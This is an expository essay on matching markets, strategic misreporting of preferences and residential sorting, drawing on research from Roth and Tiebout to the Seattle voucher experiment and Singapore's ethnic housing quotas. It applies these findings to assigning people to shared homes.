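Roth also showed that the receiving side can never gain by misreporting a first choice, only by misreporting lower ones. He suggested putting institutions on that side, because it is easier to check whether a college has followed its stated criteria than whether a student has reported her real tastes. This helps less with shared homes, where the receiving side may be private hosts with their own tastes.

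Hosts with several rooms have more ways to manipulate the assignment. Roth (1985), in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, proved that no stable procedure, even one in which colleges propose, makes honest reporting the best strategy for colleges that admit several students. Colleges can also understate how many places they have. In an example from *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Kojima and Pathak, 2009), a college with three places gets its second, third and fourth choices if it reports honestly. If it claims to have one place, it gets only its first choice, which it might prefer. A household with three spare rooms could likewise report only one.

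An assigner can remove the incentive to lie by giving up stability. In Roth's example, the men choose partners one at a time from the women who remain. No man can gain by choosing anyone but his favourite, and the women are not asked for their preferences, so they have nothing to misreport. The result is Pareto optimal, but a man and a woman may prefer each other to their partners and want to leave together.

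### Honesty and the right to live alone

Sönmez (1999), in *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*, found a similar conflict in a much wider class of problems, including the formation of groups of any size. A procedure can be strategy-proof, Pareto efficient and individually rational (nobody ends up worse off than on their own) only if, whatever people's preferences are, everyone is indifferent between all the stable assignments. Such a procedure must also choose a stable assignment whenever one exists. Sönmez uses a slightly stricter definition of stability, under which a group can break an assignment if at least one member gains and none loses.

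People who form groups are rarely so indifferent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe could rent a flat with room for all of them.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Share with Ben only | Share with both | Live alone |
| Ben | Share with both | Share with Ana only | Live alone |
| Chloe | Share with both | Live alone | Share with one of them |

Only two assignments are efficient and leave nobody worse off than living alone: all three share, or Ana and Ben share without Chloe. Both are stable, but whichever one the procedure chooses, either Ana or Ben can gain by lying. If the procedure would put all three together, Ana can claim that she would rather live alone than with both of the others. The procedure then can't place her with both, and the only efficient assignment left is Ana with Ben. If the procedure would leave Chloe out, Ben can claim that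 he would rather live alone than with only Ana, and the procedure then has to include Chloe.

Sönmez proved that no procedure can be strategy-proof, be efficient and leave nobody worse off than they would be alone when at least three people can form groups freely, or when at least four people share a pool of possible roommates. An assigner who insists on honest reports therefore has to accept some inefficiency or restrict exit. Leaving everyone alone is strategy-proof and forces nobody into company, but it separates people who would rather be together. Letting Ana choose her group, and then letting someone outside it choose from the people who remain, is strategy-proof and efficient, but Ana might choose someone who would rather be alone than with her.

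Honest reporting is easier to achieve when people care only about places. If each person owns one house and wants to trade it for a better one, there is a single stable set of trades, and the procedure that selects it is strategy-proof. Even a group lying together cannot make all its members better off. This guarantee no longer holds when people also care about their neighbours. *Strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores revisited* (Ehlers, 2018) extends Sönmez's result to people who care about what others receive, using a definition of stability in which, when a group leaves, everyone else keeps what they started with.

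### Large markets

These theorems show that someone could gain by lying under some set of preferences, but not how often this happens. In the example with two men and two women, w₁ benefits because m₁, whom she rejects, displaces m₂, who then proposes to her. In a large market with many vacancies, a chain of rejections like this will probably end before it returns to the woman who started it.

In *Marriage, honesty, and stability*, Immorlica and Mahdian (2005) formalized and proved this idea for a model with *n* men and *n* women. The women can rank all the men in any way. Each man ranks only *k* women, drawn at random from a distribution in which some women may be more popular than others. When everyone else is honest, the only people who can gain by lying are those whose partner differs between stable matchings. The expected share of such people falls to zero as *n* grows and *k* stays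 fixed.

When all women are equally popular, the expected number with more than one stable partner is at most

*eᵏ⁺¹ + k²*,

however large the market is. For lists of five names, that is about 428 women, a tiny share of a market of a million. For lists of 15 names, roughly the length that American medical graduates submit when they apply for residencies, the bound is about 8.9 million, which is far more people than take part. The formula therefore can't explain why so few of them could gain.

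Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson tested what would have happened if participants in the residency match had changed their lists. Immorlica and Mahdian report that 21 of the 24,749 applicants in 1996, fewer than one in a thousand, could have changed their match by misreporting. Kojima and Pathak report from the same research that fewer than 1% of the 3,000 to 4,000 residency programmes could have gained by shortening their lists or concealing some of their places. Both figures are based on the assumption that the submitted lists were honest.

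Kojima and Pathak extend the theory to colleges with several places. They assume that students' lists stay short as the market grows, no college is very large, the number of students does not grow much faster than the number of colleges, and every college would accept every student. Under these assumptions, if everyone else is honest, the expected share of colleges that could gain by lying about their preferences or how many places they have approaches zero as the market grows.

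Even if only a small share of participants can gain by lying, that share can include the participants who matter most. In one of Kojima and Pathak's examples, each of two colleges has a one-third chance of being any given student's first choice, however many other colleges there are. One of the two has at least a 1/36 chance of gaining from a particular lie, regardless of the market's size. The example disproves Immorlica and Mahdian's claim that in a large enough market, everyone reporting honestly is always close to an equilibrium. Kojima and Pathak prove that the claim does hold in markets where popularity is not too concentrated in a few colleges.

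A city's market for spare rooms might meet some of these conditions, but a house with twelve residents does not. The models also assume that students choose their lists independently and do not care who else attends. Friends who want to live together violate both assumptions. If one friend follows the other from house to house, a chain of rejections is more likely to affect people near where it began, and the theorems do not cover that case.

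### Misreporting when honesty is best

People may not report honestly even when a procedure is strategy-proof. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, studied applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, which used deferred acceptance. Applicants could rank the same programme twice, once with funding and once without. The funding had no strings attached, and the organisers told applicants that receiving it was a sign of ability, that their lists would not be published, and that honesty was the best strategy. A large fraction still ranked a programme without funding above the same programme with funding.

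This is unusually strong field evidence of misreporting. Few people would prefer a course without funding to the same course with it, whereas someone who ranks a famous university last may just dislike the city. Hassidim and colleagues point out that the true number may be much higher, because the method detects only one kind of misreport. Weaker applicants were more likely to misreport, perhaps because they feared that asking for funding would reduce their chance of a place. That fear would be reasonable in many ordinary applications, but not under this procedure.

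Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, recruited 1,714 medical students immediately after they had taken part in the American residency match. The students completed a similar online matching task in which their payment depended on the outcome. Although honesty was the best strategy, 23% misreported their preferences. The rate may differ in the match itself, where students have more at stake and more time to seek advice. But inexperience is a weak explanation for the misreporting, because these students had just used the real procedure.

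Some apparent mistakes may be deliberate. A person who hates disappointment may rank a job she expects to get above a better one that will probably reject her, so that she never has to hope for the better one. This would fit the pattern among weak applicants. It would also mean the misreports did them little harm, since the funded places would probably have rejected them anyway. But their rankings would still mislead anyone who used them as data. For example, a program that learned preferences from the Israeli lists might wrongly conclude that some students prefer an unfunded place to a funded one.

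In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues tested different ways of explaining the procedure and its incentives. The explanations had small effects on behaviour on average, but participants whose understanding exceeded a certain threshold reported their true preferences at very high rates.

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed changing the procedure instead. He called a procedure obviously strategy-proof if people can see that honesty is best without working out what everyone else might do. Consider the first moment at which an honest person and a liar would act differently. From that point on, the worst result of honesty must be at least as good as the best result of lying:

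*worst result of honesty ≥ best result of lying*.

Suppose people choose rooms one at a time. When Finn's turn comes, he gets whichever remaining room he names, so naming his favourite is obviously best. If he submits a ranking in advance and a computer chooses for him in the same order, an honest ranking is still best, but he has to trust or understand the computer to know that. In Li's laboratory experiments, people made fewer mistakes when they chose in turn than when they submitted lists.

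Deferred acceptance fails Li's test. Suppose Finn likes Park best, then Reyes, then Quinn. If he proposes to Park first, he might end up with Quinn, whereas he might get Reyes by proposing to Reyes first. The worst result of honesty is therefore worse than the best result of lying, even though lying never helps him. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no procedure that always produces a stable matching is obviously strategy-proof for either side.

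Choosing in turn also works less well in a shared environment. If Finn cares who takes the room next to his, he can't know what he is choosing until the others have chosen. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, a summary of research on school choice, also reports that participants still misreported their preferences when honesty was supposedly the obvious best strategy. They seemed to follow rules of thumb based on what they knew about priorities and capacities.

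### When behaviour is the report

Software that infers preferences from behaviour has the same incentive problem, because people can misreport their preferences by changing how they act. Roth noted in 1982 that a procedure can elicit preferences through actions, and that one can then ask whether people have reason to act straightforwardly.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe the difference with a simple model. At time *t*, a platform shows a user an item *Zₜ* and she responds with behaviour *Bₜ*, such as watching it or pressing "like". A naive user chooses the response that gives her the highest immediate payoff, *U(Zₜ, Bₜ)*. A strategic user tries to maximize the expected total,

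*U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)*,

because she believes that her response today affects what she sees later. She may enjoy a cat video but skip it to avoid seeing nothing but cats for a week.

To test whether people do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people. They analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme results. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay them. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told another that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told a third nothing new. Separately, they told half of all participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. The other half believed the study was about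 the tastes of the general population.

The player actually chose songs at random in both sessions, so differences between the groups could not come from better or worse recommendations. People who believed likes and dislikes mattered most used them 1.9 times as much as people who believed listening time mattered most. Those who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure. This second difference depended on whether participants had something to gain, which makes it less likely that they were merely trying to please the researchers. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to influence algorithms in everyday life. Some browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored songs they liked so that they would not hear too many similar ones.

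Most of these listeners probably pressed "like" more often to help the algorithm understand them, not to deceive it, and one person's good playlist does not make another's worse. Shared spaces have limited places, so people may have a reason to mislead. If two people want the only spare room in a friendly house, each may gain by appearing easier to live with than they are. The music experiment shows that people respond to what they think an algorithm measures, but not how far they would go to beat a rival.

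Systems that learn from past behaviour may have a problem once people know how their behaviour is used. A housing office might collect accurate data on the hours residents spend together before those hours affect assignments. Once residents learn that the office counts those hours, they may no longer predict who gets along.

Behaviour that takes time, money or effort is harder to fake. Few refugees would move to another city just to influence a model like the one Acharya and colleagues trained on past moves, whereas a click takes almost no effort. An assigner could give more weight to more demanding actions, but people with less money or free time would then find it harder to express what they want. The assigner could also keep its rules secret, but people would still guess at them, and some would guess wrong.

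### When questions shape the answers

Few people will rank hundreds of possible flatmates when asked directly. *Active Learning for Matching Problems* (2012) proposes choosing questions according to the assignment the system is trying to make. If Ana's opinion of one person could change the assignment and her opinion of another could not, the system should ask about the first. This saves effort, but earlier answers can then determine which questions come next.

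Suppose a housing office has a chatbot that asks people about one possible flatmate at a time and stops as soon as two people accept each other. It first asks Ana about Chloe. Ana would rather live with Chloe than alone, so if she answers honestly, she is matched with Chloe. But she would prefer Ben, who would accept her, and if she says no to Chloe, the chatbot asks about Ben next and matches them. Stopping at the first match therefore gives Ana a reason to lie. The office could remove this reason by asking about everyone before deciding and then using a strategy-proof procedure, if one exists for the problem, but that requires more questions.

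The order of the questions can also mislead an honest person. If Ana first says that she wants a quiet home, the chatbot may stop mentioning talkative people, including one she would have liked. Her answers would be true, but the office would never learn about her best option. A question can also reveal something about the available flatmates. If the chatbot asks whether she minds smokers, she may infer that the next available flatmate smokes and answer more strictly than she otherwise would.

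Language models could make longer interviews cheaper and let people explain what they want in their own words. Research on language models and matching has mostly examined tasks other than interviewing. *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can reason about rankings, and *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) tests them on assigning students to colleges. In the second study, no single prompting style worked best for every model. Detailed instructions seemed to suit basic models, while general guidelines were enough for models trained to reason. An assigner can avoid this dependence on prompts by running deferred acceptance in ordinary software, but the software still needs rankings that reflect what people want.

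*From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) comes closer to addressing how preferences form. It uses language models to simulate people who search for partners, see only a few options at a time and learn from experience. It also discusses earlier simulations by Robert Axtell and Steven Kimbrough, in which decentralized search gave people higher average welfare than deferred acceptance but did not guarantee stability. Simulated people can help researchers compare procedures, but they can't show whether a chatbot would correctly understand a real person or whether that person would tell it the truth. In a direct test, researchers would have a model interview people and predict whom they would want to live with, then compare its predictions with the choices people make after meeting. To detect whether the questions influence people, the researchers would also need to vary them at random.

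### Preferences that people learn only by contact

Sometimes people can't report what they want because they don't yet know. Shah, Ferguson and Marden (2024), in *Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences*, studied proposers who start with no knowledge of their own preferences and learn by matching with different people. A simple learning rule eventually leads them, with high probability, to the stable matching that is best for proposers. It requires no central assigner and no communication beyond the proposals. However, trying out flatmates takes much longer than trying out songs.

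Zong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Match*, built a simulated market, Learn2Match, to study this delay. Its participants are workers and firms, but the structure could also describe lodgers and hosts. Each has a hidden profile, and the value of a match depends on how well two profiles fit. An interview gives a noisy impression of the other side. If a pair match, they get a clearer signal, and the visible part of each profile grows with the time they spend together:

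*visible share = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × time together))*.

In the main experiments, *λ* is 1, so the visible share rises from 50% at the start to 73% after one period and 95% after three. Either side can leave at any time.

Zong and colleagues compared two learning methods. The first sends every worker to every firm in a fixed rotation, estimates everyone's preferences and then runs deferred acceptance. In the second, each participant uses reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error whom to interview, when to match and when to leave. They tested both methods in a market with five participants on each side and in one with 20.

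Reinforcement learning produced higher total welfare in both markets. Its participants interviewed a few candidates and then stayed for long periods with promising ones. The rotation showed more accurately which matching would be stable. With reinforcement learning, many pairs never met, so participants could not know whether they would have preferred each other. A market like this can look settled because participants have not met the people they would prefer.

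Part of the welfare result follows from how the simulation defines rewards. The reward for a match depends on the visible part of the profiles, so it rises as the same pair stay together. This may be realistic for jobs, where people gain skills, but flatmates sometimes like each other less over time. The simulated participants also can't misrepresent themselves, because interview errors are random, whereas a real applicant for a room can deliberately hide that they play the drums.

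The rotation would be hard to impose on real people. If one period represented a month, as Zong and colleagues suggest it could, a single round of trials in the larger market would take 20 months, and the whole simulation would last 50 years. Someone who liked her first host would have to leave and try 19 others, mainly so that the assigner could learn more about everyone's preferences. She would probably refuse if she could, and the assigner would lose the information it needed to find a stable assignment.

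## Residential data: how people sort when they can move

Economists have long treated moves from one town to another as evidence of what people want. An assigner that learns from past moves, as Acharya and colleagues proposed for refugees, relies on the same reasoning, which works only if people could have lived somewhere else.

### Tiebout: voting by moving

Towns can also face misreporting. If a town taxes people according to how much they say they value its parks, they have reason to understate that value and let others pay for the parks. Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) argued that people reveal their true preferences when they choose where to live. A family with children may pick a town that spends heavily on schools, while a golfer may pick one with a municipal course. Each town's taxes and services are more or less fixed, so people sort themselves among towns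 instead of arguing over one town's budget.

The model has seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, and they go wherever suits them best.
2. They know every town's taxes and services.
3. They have many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs do not limit where they live. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
5. One town's services have no effect on other towns.
6. Each town has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something such as the length of its beach is fixed.
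7. Towns below their ideal size try to attract people, towns above it try to lose them, and the rest try to stay as they are.

Tiebout knew that some of these were unrealistic. If one town sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, for example, the next town benefits. He also discussed the cost of moving. Suppose lifeguards win a pay rise, and taxes go up in every town with a beach. A resident who rarely swims will leave only if the tax saving is worth the trouble. In general, a household in town A moves to town B only if

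*v(B) − v(A) > c*,

where *v* is the value it puts on living in a town, after taxes, and *c* is what it would lose by moving. If the household stays, we learn only that no other town is better by more than *c*. When *c* is large, that is very little.

Tiebout added in a footnote that people also want to live among "nice" people, and that having more communities to choose from would help them do so. But neighbours are harder to choose than beaches, because every arrival and departure changes who the neighbours are.

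Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, made the theory rigorous and proved that it leads to a Pareto optimum, but only under special assumptions that make local public goods "essentially private". Tiebout had come close to admitting this. The strictest version of his model has infinitely many towns, and serving twice as many people takes twice as many services, so each person could be a separate municipality.

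Bewley also used counterexamples to show how a more general theory fails. Two simplified cases, with invented details, illustrate the problem. In the first, two people live in separate towns, and each pays for one concert a year. If they lived in the same town, both could attend two concerts for the same money. But each sees that the other town also offers one concert at the same tax, so neither moves. In the second, each of two towns has one resident who wants parks and one who wants libraries, so each town splits its budget equally. All four would be better off if the park lovers shared one town and the library lovers the other. But the towns are currently identical, so nobody has a reason to move alone.

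In both cases, a group would want to break the arrangement, but no individual would. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the lack of moves that people had what they wanted. *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* (Stiglitz, 1982) likewise found that the usual case for competitive markets extends to local public goods only under "fairly restrictive" assumptions.

### Schelling: how mild preferences can separate people

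In Tiebout's main model, people choose a town for its services. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, studied what happens when they choose a place for its residents. In a small example based on one of his arguments, nine green people and nine blue people live in two buildings, North and South, with 12 flats each. Each person has their own flat and is content as long as at least a third of the people in their building, counting themselves, belong to their own group.

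| Step | North | South | Who is discontented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 green, 3 blue | 3 green, 6 blue | Nobody |
| One blue moves to South for a larger flat | 6 green, 2 blue | 3 green, 7 blue | Blues in North (25%) and greens in South (30%) |
| The other two blues move to South | 6 green | 3 green, 9 blue | Greens in South (25%) |
| The three greens move to North | 9 green | 9 blue | Nobody |

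Everyone would have accepted being outnumbered two to one, yet the groups end up completely separated because one person wanted a larger flat. Nobody can reverse this alone, because a blue who moved back to North would be the only blue among ten residents and would want to leave again. If four people from each building swapped places at the same time, everyone would be content, but someone would have to organize the swap.

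Schelling also ran larger versions by hand. In one, he placed 70 people, half from each group, in random order along a line. Each wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be from their own group, and anyone discontented moved to the nearest spot that met this demand. At first, 26 people were discontented. After two rounds of moves everyone was content, but they had formed six clusters, and 81.5% of people's neighbours were from their own group. Thirty people had no neighbour from the other group. A line that alternated between the groups would also have satisfied everyone.

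How far people separate depends on what share of similar neighbours they demand and on how space is divided. On a checkerboard, where each person looked only at the surrounding squares, people who demanded that half their neighbours be like them ended up with at least four like neighbours for every unlike one. When they demanded about a third, they ended up with fewer than 1.5 for every unlike one. A demand for a third is enough to separate the two buildings completely because everyone in a building shares the same neighbourhood, so each departure affects all of them. An assigner should therefore worry more about chains of departures when filling a shared house than when spreading people across a city.

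In another run, people wanted three neighbours like themselves in the eight surrounding squares and did not care how many of the other group lived nearby. They separated almost as sharply as people who had wanted half their neighbours to be like them, and just over 75% of their neighbours were from their own group. The same pattern can therefore come from seeking one's own group or from avoiding the other, and Schelling warned against inferring motives from it.

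Schelling's model has no prices, and people in it do not anticipate each other's moves. It also leaves out organized discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, both of which he thought might matter more than the process he was studying. *The Schelling Model* (2012) goes further, arguing that the model has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in the United States. The model proves only that mild preferences could produce strong segregation, so data are needed to show whether this happened.

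### House prices, tipping and pollution

House prices might reveal how much people care about their neighbours, but simple comparisons are misleading. Homes near well-educated people may cost more because of those people, or because of the sea view that attracted them. To separate these explanations, the economists Patrick Bayer, Fernando Ferreira and Robert McMillan used detailed census records from the San Francisco Bay Area in a 2007 study to compare homes on opposite sides of school attendance boundaries. Homes across the street from each other have much the same surroundings but different schools, and the neighbours differ too because the schools attract different families.

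The study found that households would pay less than 1% more for a home if the local school's average performance rose by 5%. Much of the apparent premium for richer and better-educated neighbours came from other advantages of the areas where they lived. The share of Black residents had no direct effect on prices. Prices were lower in areas with more Black residents because those areas were worse in ways the data did not record. The model also suggested that households preferred neighbours of their own race and level of education. This can be true even though racial composition had no direct effect on prices, because groups with opposite tastes can settle in different areas without raising or lowering prices overall.

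A year later, David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein looked for tipping points, where a small change in a neighbourhood's make-up sets off a large change in who lives there. Using American census data from 1970 to 2000, they estimated the minority share at which growth in the white population dropped sharply in some of each city's neighbourhoods, then tested the estimate on the others. Most cities had a tipping point, typically at a minority share between 5% and 20%. It was higher in cities where white residents had more tolerant racial attitudes. Rents and house prices showed little sign of a jump at the same point.

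Gradual differences between neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain a sudden drop, so this is good evidence that the racial mix affected where white people lived. It does not show whether white residents moved out or fewer moved in. William Easterly tested Schelling's model on census data from the same decades and concluded in 2009 that it largely failed. He found that white people left mostly white neighbourhoods faster than more mixed ones. The disagreement may come partly from method, because Card, Mas and Rothstein let the tipping point differ from city to city.

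Pollution allows a clearer test of Tiebout's idea, because it can change while the rest of a place stays much the same. In 2008, Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh studied urban California using a federal register of toxic emissions from industrial plants. Compared with similar areas, places where polluters left gained people, and places where new ones appeared lost them. So people do move in response to changes in their surroundings. But cleaner air can also raise rents, and in these data a tenant who leaves because she can no longer afford the area looks like someone who doesn't care about clean air.

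Later work complicates these results. Banzhaf and Walsh showed in a 2013 model that improving services in a poorly served minority neighbourhood can increase segregation, because better-off minority households no longer have to live in a mixed area to get good services. In a 2016 paper, Bayer, McMillan and two colleagues followed Bay Area home buyers over a decade and found that ignoring moving costs and expectations about the future biases estimates of what people would pay for cleaner air, less crime or particular neighbours. But researchers can only include the obstacles to moving that they know about, and some are hard to see in records of who lives where.

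### Seattle: what happens when someone helps with the search

*Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) tested for such obstacles directly in an experiment with 712 low-income families in the Seattle area. The families had children and received government housing vouchers, which contributed an average of $1,540 a month towards rent. They could use the vouchers throughout the area. Yet before the experiment, only about 12% of voucher holders had moved to high-opportunity neighbourhoods, which the researchers defined as roughly the top third by how well children from poor families later did as adults.

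The families might have preferred other areas, perhaps to be near relatives, or something might have been stopping them from moving. In the first phase, the researchers offered extra help to a randomly chosen half of the families. Staff called navigators spent about six hours with each family. They helped with applications, approached landlords and paid some deposits and fees, at a total cost of $2,670 per family. The navigators only helped with moves to high-opportunity areas, but families could still use their vouchers elsewhere.

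Of the families offered help, 53.2% moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15.4% of those not offered it. About 87% of each group found a home with their vouchers, so the help changed where families moved but not whether they could use their vouchers.

Three years later, 58.6% of the families offered help were living in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22.4% of the others. In a survey after the move, 64.2% of those offered help were very satisfied with their new neighbourhood, compared with 45.5% of the others. These results suggest that the families wanted their new homes and didn't accept them only because the navigators had done the work.

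In the second phase, the researchers tested which kind of help mattered. Giving families information about the areas and money for moving raised the share who moved there by 8.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Adding limited help with the search brought the increase to 13.8 points, and the full service brought it to 40.8.

These results are hard to explain by tastes and budgets alone. For a few hours of help to change their choice, the families who moved would have to have been almost indifferent between the two kinds of area. But then the money should have changed their choice too, and they should not have been so much more satisfied afterwards. Bergman and colleagues conclude that many low-income families live in low-opportunity areas because of barriers in the housing search. They contrast this with models that omit such barriers, including the one by Bayer, Ferreira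 and McMillan, which imply that poorer households strongly prefer poorer neighbourhoods.

Still, nearly half of the families offered full help in the first phase did not move to a high-opportunity area, and some of them may have preferred to live elsewhere. The navigators may also have changed what some families wanted. In interviews, 31% of those who had moved to a high-opportunity area with the navigators' help described becoming more motivated to move there, often because it now seemed possible. The experiment also provides little evidence about externalities. The 118 families who moved to these areas in the first phase spread across 46 neighbourhoods, too few to change any of them much. A programme for every voucher holder could change who lives in those neighbourhoods, and perhaps what made them good for children.

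The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has tested similar help at eight other sites. Lubell, Gubits and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Cycle Evaluation Report*, analysed the first 596 families. Within a year, almost 24% of those offered full help had moved to an opportunity area, compared with 4% of the others. The effect was about half as large as in Seattle, perhaps partly because, as Lubell and colleagues note, most participants already had vouchers, and many could therefore stay where they were. According to the Metropolitan Council, one of the participating agencies, the department later decided to end enrolment and data collection in June 2026, almost two years early.

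### Singapore: a limit on sorting

In Singapore, one barrier to moving is a published cap, in place since 1989, on the share of each main ethnic group in every public housing block and neighbourhood. When the economist Maisy Wong studied the country's housing in the mid-2000s, about 82% of residents lived in public housing, and nearly all of these households owned their flats and could resell them. The population was 77% Chinese, 14% Malay and 8% Indian, and the caps for a block were 87%, 25% and 13%, respectively.

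Nobody has to move out of a block where a group exceeds its cap, but sales that would raise that group's share further are illegal. In a block at its Chinese cap, a Malay or Indian owner cannot sell to a Chinese buyer, while a Chinese owner can sell to anyone. Suppose Chinese buyers would pay $210,000 for a flat there and other buyers $200,000. A Chinese owner can get $210,000, but the Malay owner next door can get only $200,000 for an identical flat. In this case, a policy meant to keep neighbourhoods mixed costs a minority owner $10,000.

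*Estimating Ethnic Preferences Using Ethnic Housing Quotas in Singapore* (Wong, 2012) looked for such price gaps by matching more than 500,000 names in the phone book to ethnic groups and combining them with 23,199 resale prices from 2005 and 2006. Prices jumped by 3% to 8% at the caps. In neighbourhoods at the Chinese cap, prices were about 1.5% lower for each additional percentage point of Malay buyers. If all groups had been willing to pay the same for these flats, the caps would not have affected prices. A companion paper, *Estimating the Distortionary Effects of Ethnic Quotas in Singapore Using Housing Transactions* (Wong, 2013), found price differences of 3% to 5% and estimated that flats in blocks above a cap took 1 to 1.4 months longer to sell.

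A Chinese family may choose a mostly Chinese area for its neighbours, or for a nearby temple or Chinese-language kindergarten. Location data alone cannot separate these motives, so Wong also used the price gaps. She estimated that all three groups wanted some neighbours from their own group but, once they had enough, preferred additional neighbours from other groups. Yet 9% of neighbourhoods were at their Chinese cap in an average month. Wong suggests that local amenities may have drawn Chinese residents there, so location data alone might overstate their desire for Chinese neighbours. However, she had no data on income or on individual buyers' ethnicity, so some of the apparent ethnic preference may reflect differences in wealth.

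Quotas can also prevent the chain of moves that Schelling described. In the two-building example, a cap of two-thirds on each group would have stopped the first blue from moving to South, and everyone else would have stayed content. One person would have had to give up a larger flat. Wong estimated that about a third of Singapore's neighbourhoods were close to the ethnic mix that would maximize total welfare. Quotas were already in place, so the estimate doesn't show how much they helped.

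### Learning from past moves

Suppose a placement algorithm learns where families want to live from where earlier families moved. What it observes is

*share who move to an area = share who want to × share of those who can*.

If 15% of families move to an area, it may be that 15% want to live there and all of them can, or that 60% want to and only a quarter of them can. More data on moves can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same moves.

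The Seattle experiment shows how large the error can be. About 15% of the families who got no extra help chose high-opportunity areas, compared with more than half of those who got help. The experiment assigned families to the two groups at random, so their preferences were similar to begin with, but an algorithm would have inferred very different preferences from each group's choices. If the algorithm then sent new families to the areas that earlier families seemed to prefer, its placements would add to the evidence that such families belong there.

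The model that Acharya and colleagues trained on refugees' departures has a similar weakness. If two families dislike a city equally and only one can afford to leave, the algorithm will count families like the one that stayed as content there, and it may send more of them. Departures can also be an unreliable sign of dislike, since some people leave because their rent has gone up.

Past moves also depend on who the neighbours were at the time. An algorithm trained on the final step of the two-building example would predict that greens want to live only with greens, although all of them had been content in a building that was two-thirds blue. Using that prediction to place people would keep apart two groups who were willing to live together.

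Some constraints are easy to record. Singapore publishes which blocks have reached their caps, so an analyst can tell which buyers could not have bought there. A housing office could keep records of failed applications and of which homes each family could afford. But records would probably miss much of what kept the Seattle families from moving, such as lack of time and the belief that no landlord would accept them. To find such barriers, an assigner could offer a random sample of people real help with moving. If many of those it had counted as satisfied then left, that would show they had stayed because they lacked help.

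## Historical evidence: intentional communities and the right to leave

Tiebout's families chose between towns with different taxes and services. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick extended the idea to whole ways of life in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argued that if people can found any community they like and leave any they dislike, the communities that last will be those their members prefer. Communes partly test this argument. People have founded them by choice for more than two centuries. Some communes let members who left take back what they had brought, while others gave them nothing.

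### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world, including its other inhabitants, by imagining it. They have the same power, so they can move to any world they imagine and like better. Nozick calls a world an "association" if everyone may leave it and an "east-berlin" if some people may not, after the half of the city whose government had walled its citizens in. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather live in and that other people would also be willing to stay in.

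An imagined world can last only if everyone in it is willing to stay, which rules out many fantasies. If you imagine a world in which everyone else is your servant, they will imagine the same world without you and move there. Brilliant and generous friends will stay only if you add as much to their lives as anyone they could have in your place. Nozick compared this with a competitive market in which associations bid for each member, and none will offer her more than her presence is worth to the others.

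A stable association in Nozick's model is much like a stable assignment, since no one can do better by leaving, alone or in a group. But a blocking group can use only what its members control, whereas people in the model can create land, houses and company from nothing. Nozick recognized that real communities affect one another, that it takes time and money to learn about them and move between them, and that some would try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

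For the real world, Nozick proposed a minimal state that protects people's rights and lets them form communities of any kind. A community could ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members had agreed to join. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he did not describe the best community himself because he thought people and their relationships were so complex that nobody was likely to be able to design a single ideal pattern for society, even if one existed. People would have to try many patterns and abandon those that failed.

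This method works only if people leave bad communities. People may stay if leaving would ruin them, so a bad community can last as long as a good one.

### Is permission to leave enough?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relied even more heavily on the right to leave in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains the metaphor in Kukathas's title, in which a liberal society is a sea and its associations are islands. The society is liberal because people can form associations and move between them, even if a particular association has harsh rules. Most liberals consider these freedoms necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking they are also sufficient.

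Kukathas bases his argument on conscience. Suppose a religious group expects women to stay at home. If the state forces the group to change, members must act against their beliefs, whereas a woman who objects can still leave if the state does nothing. Critics reply that she may have no money and no idea how to live elsewhere. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), a largely sympathetic review, quotes Kukathas's answer that "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom."

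He is right that a high exit cost does not always mean something is wrong. An employer who doubles your salary gives you more to lose by resigning, but you are as free to resign as before. People in happy marriages would also lose a great deal by leaving. A high exit cost is a problem when a group creates it by making life outside worse, for example by keeping girls out of school so that they cannot later earn a living on their own.

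The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn from childhood that their duty is to their family. A woman may then have a legal right to leave that she cannot realistically use. Being unable to leave also weakens her position if she stays, because a husband who knows that his wife has nowhere to go has less reason to listen to her.

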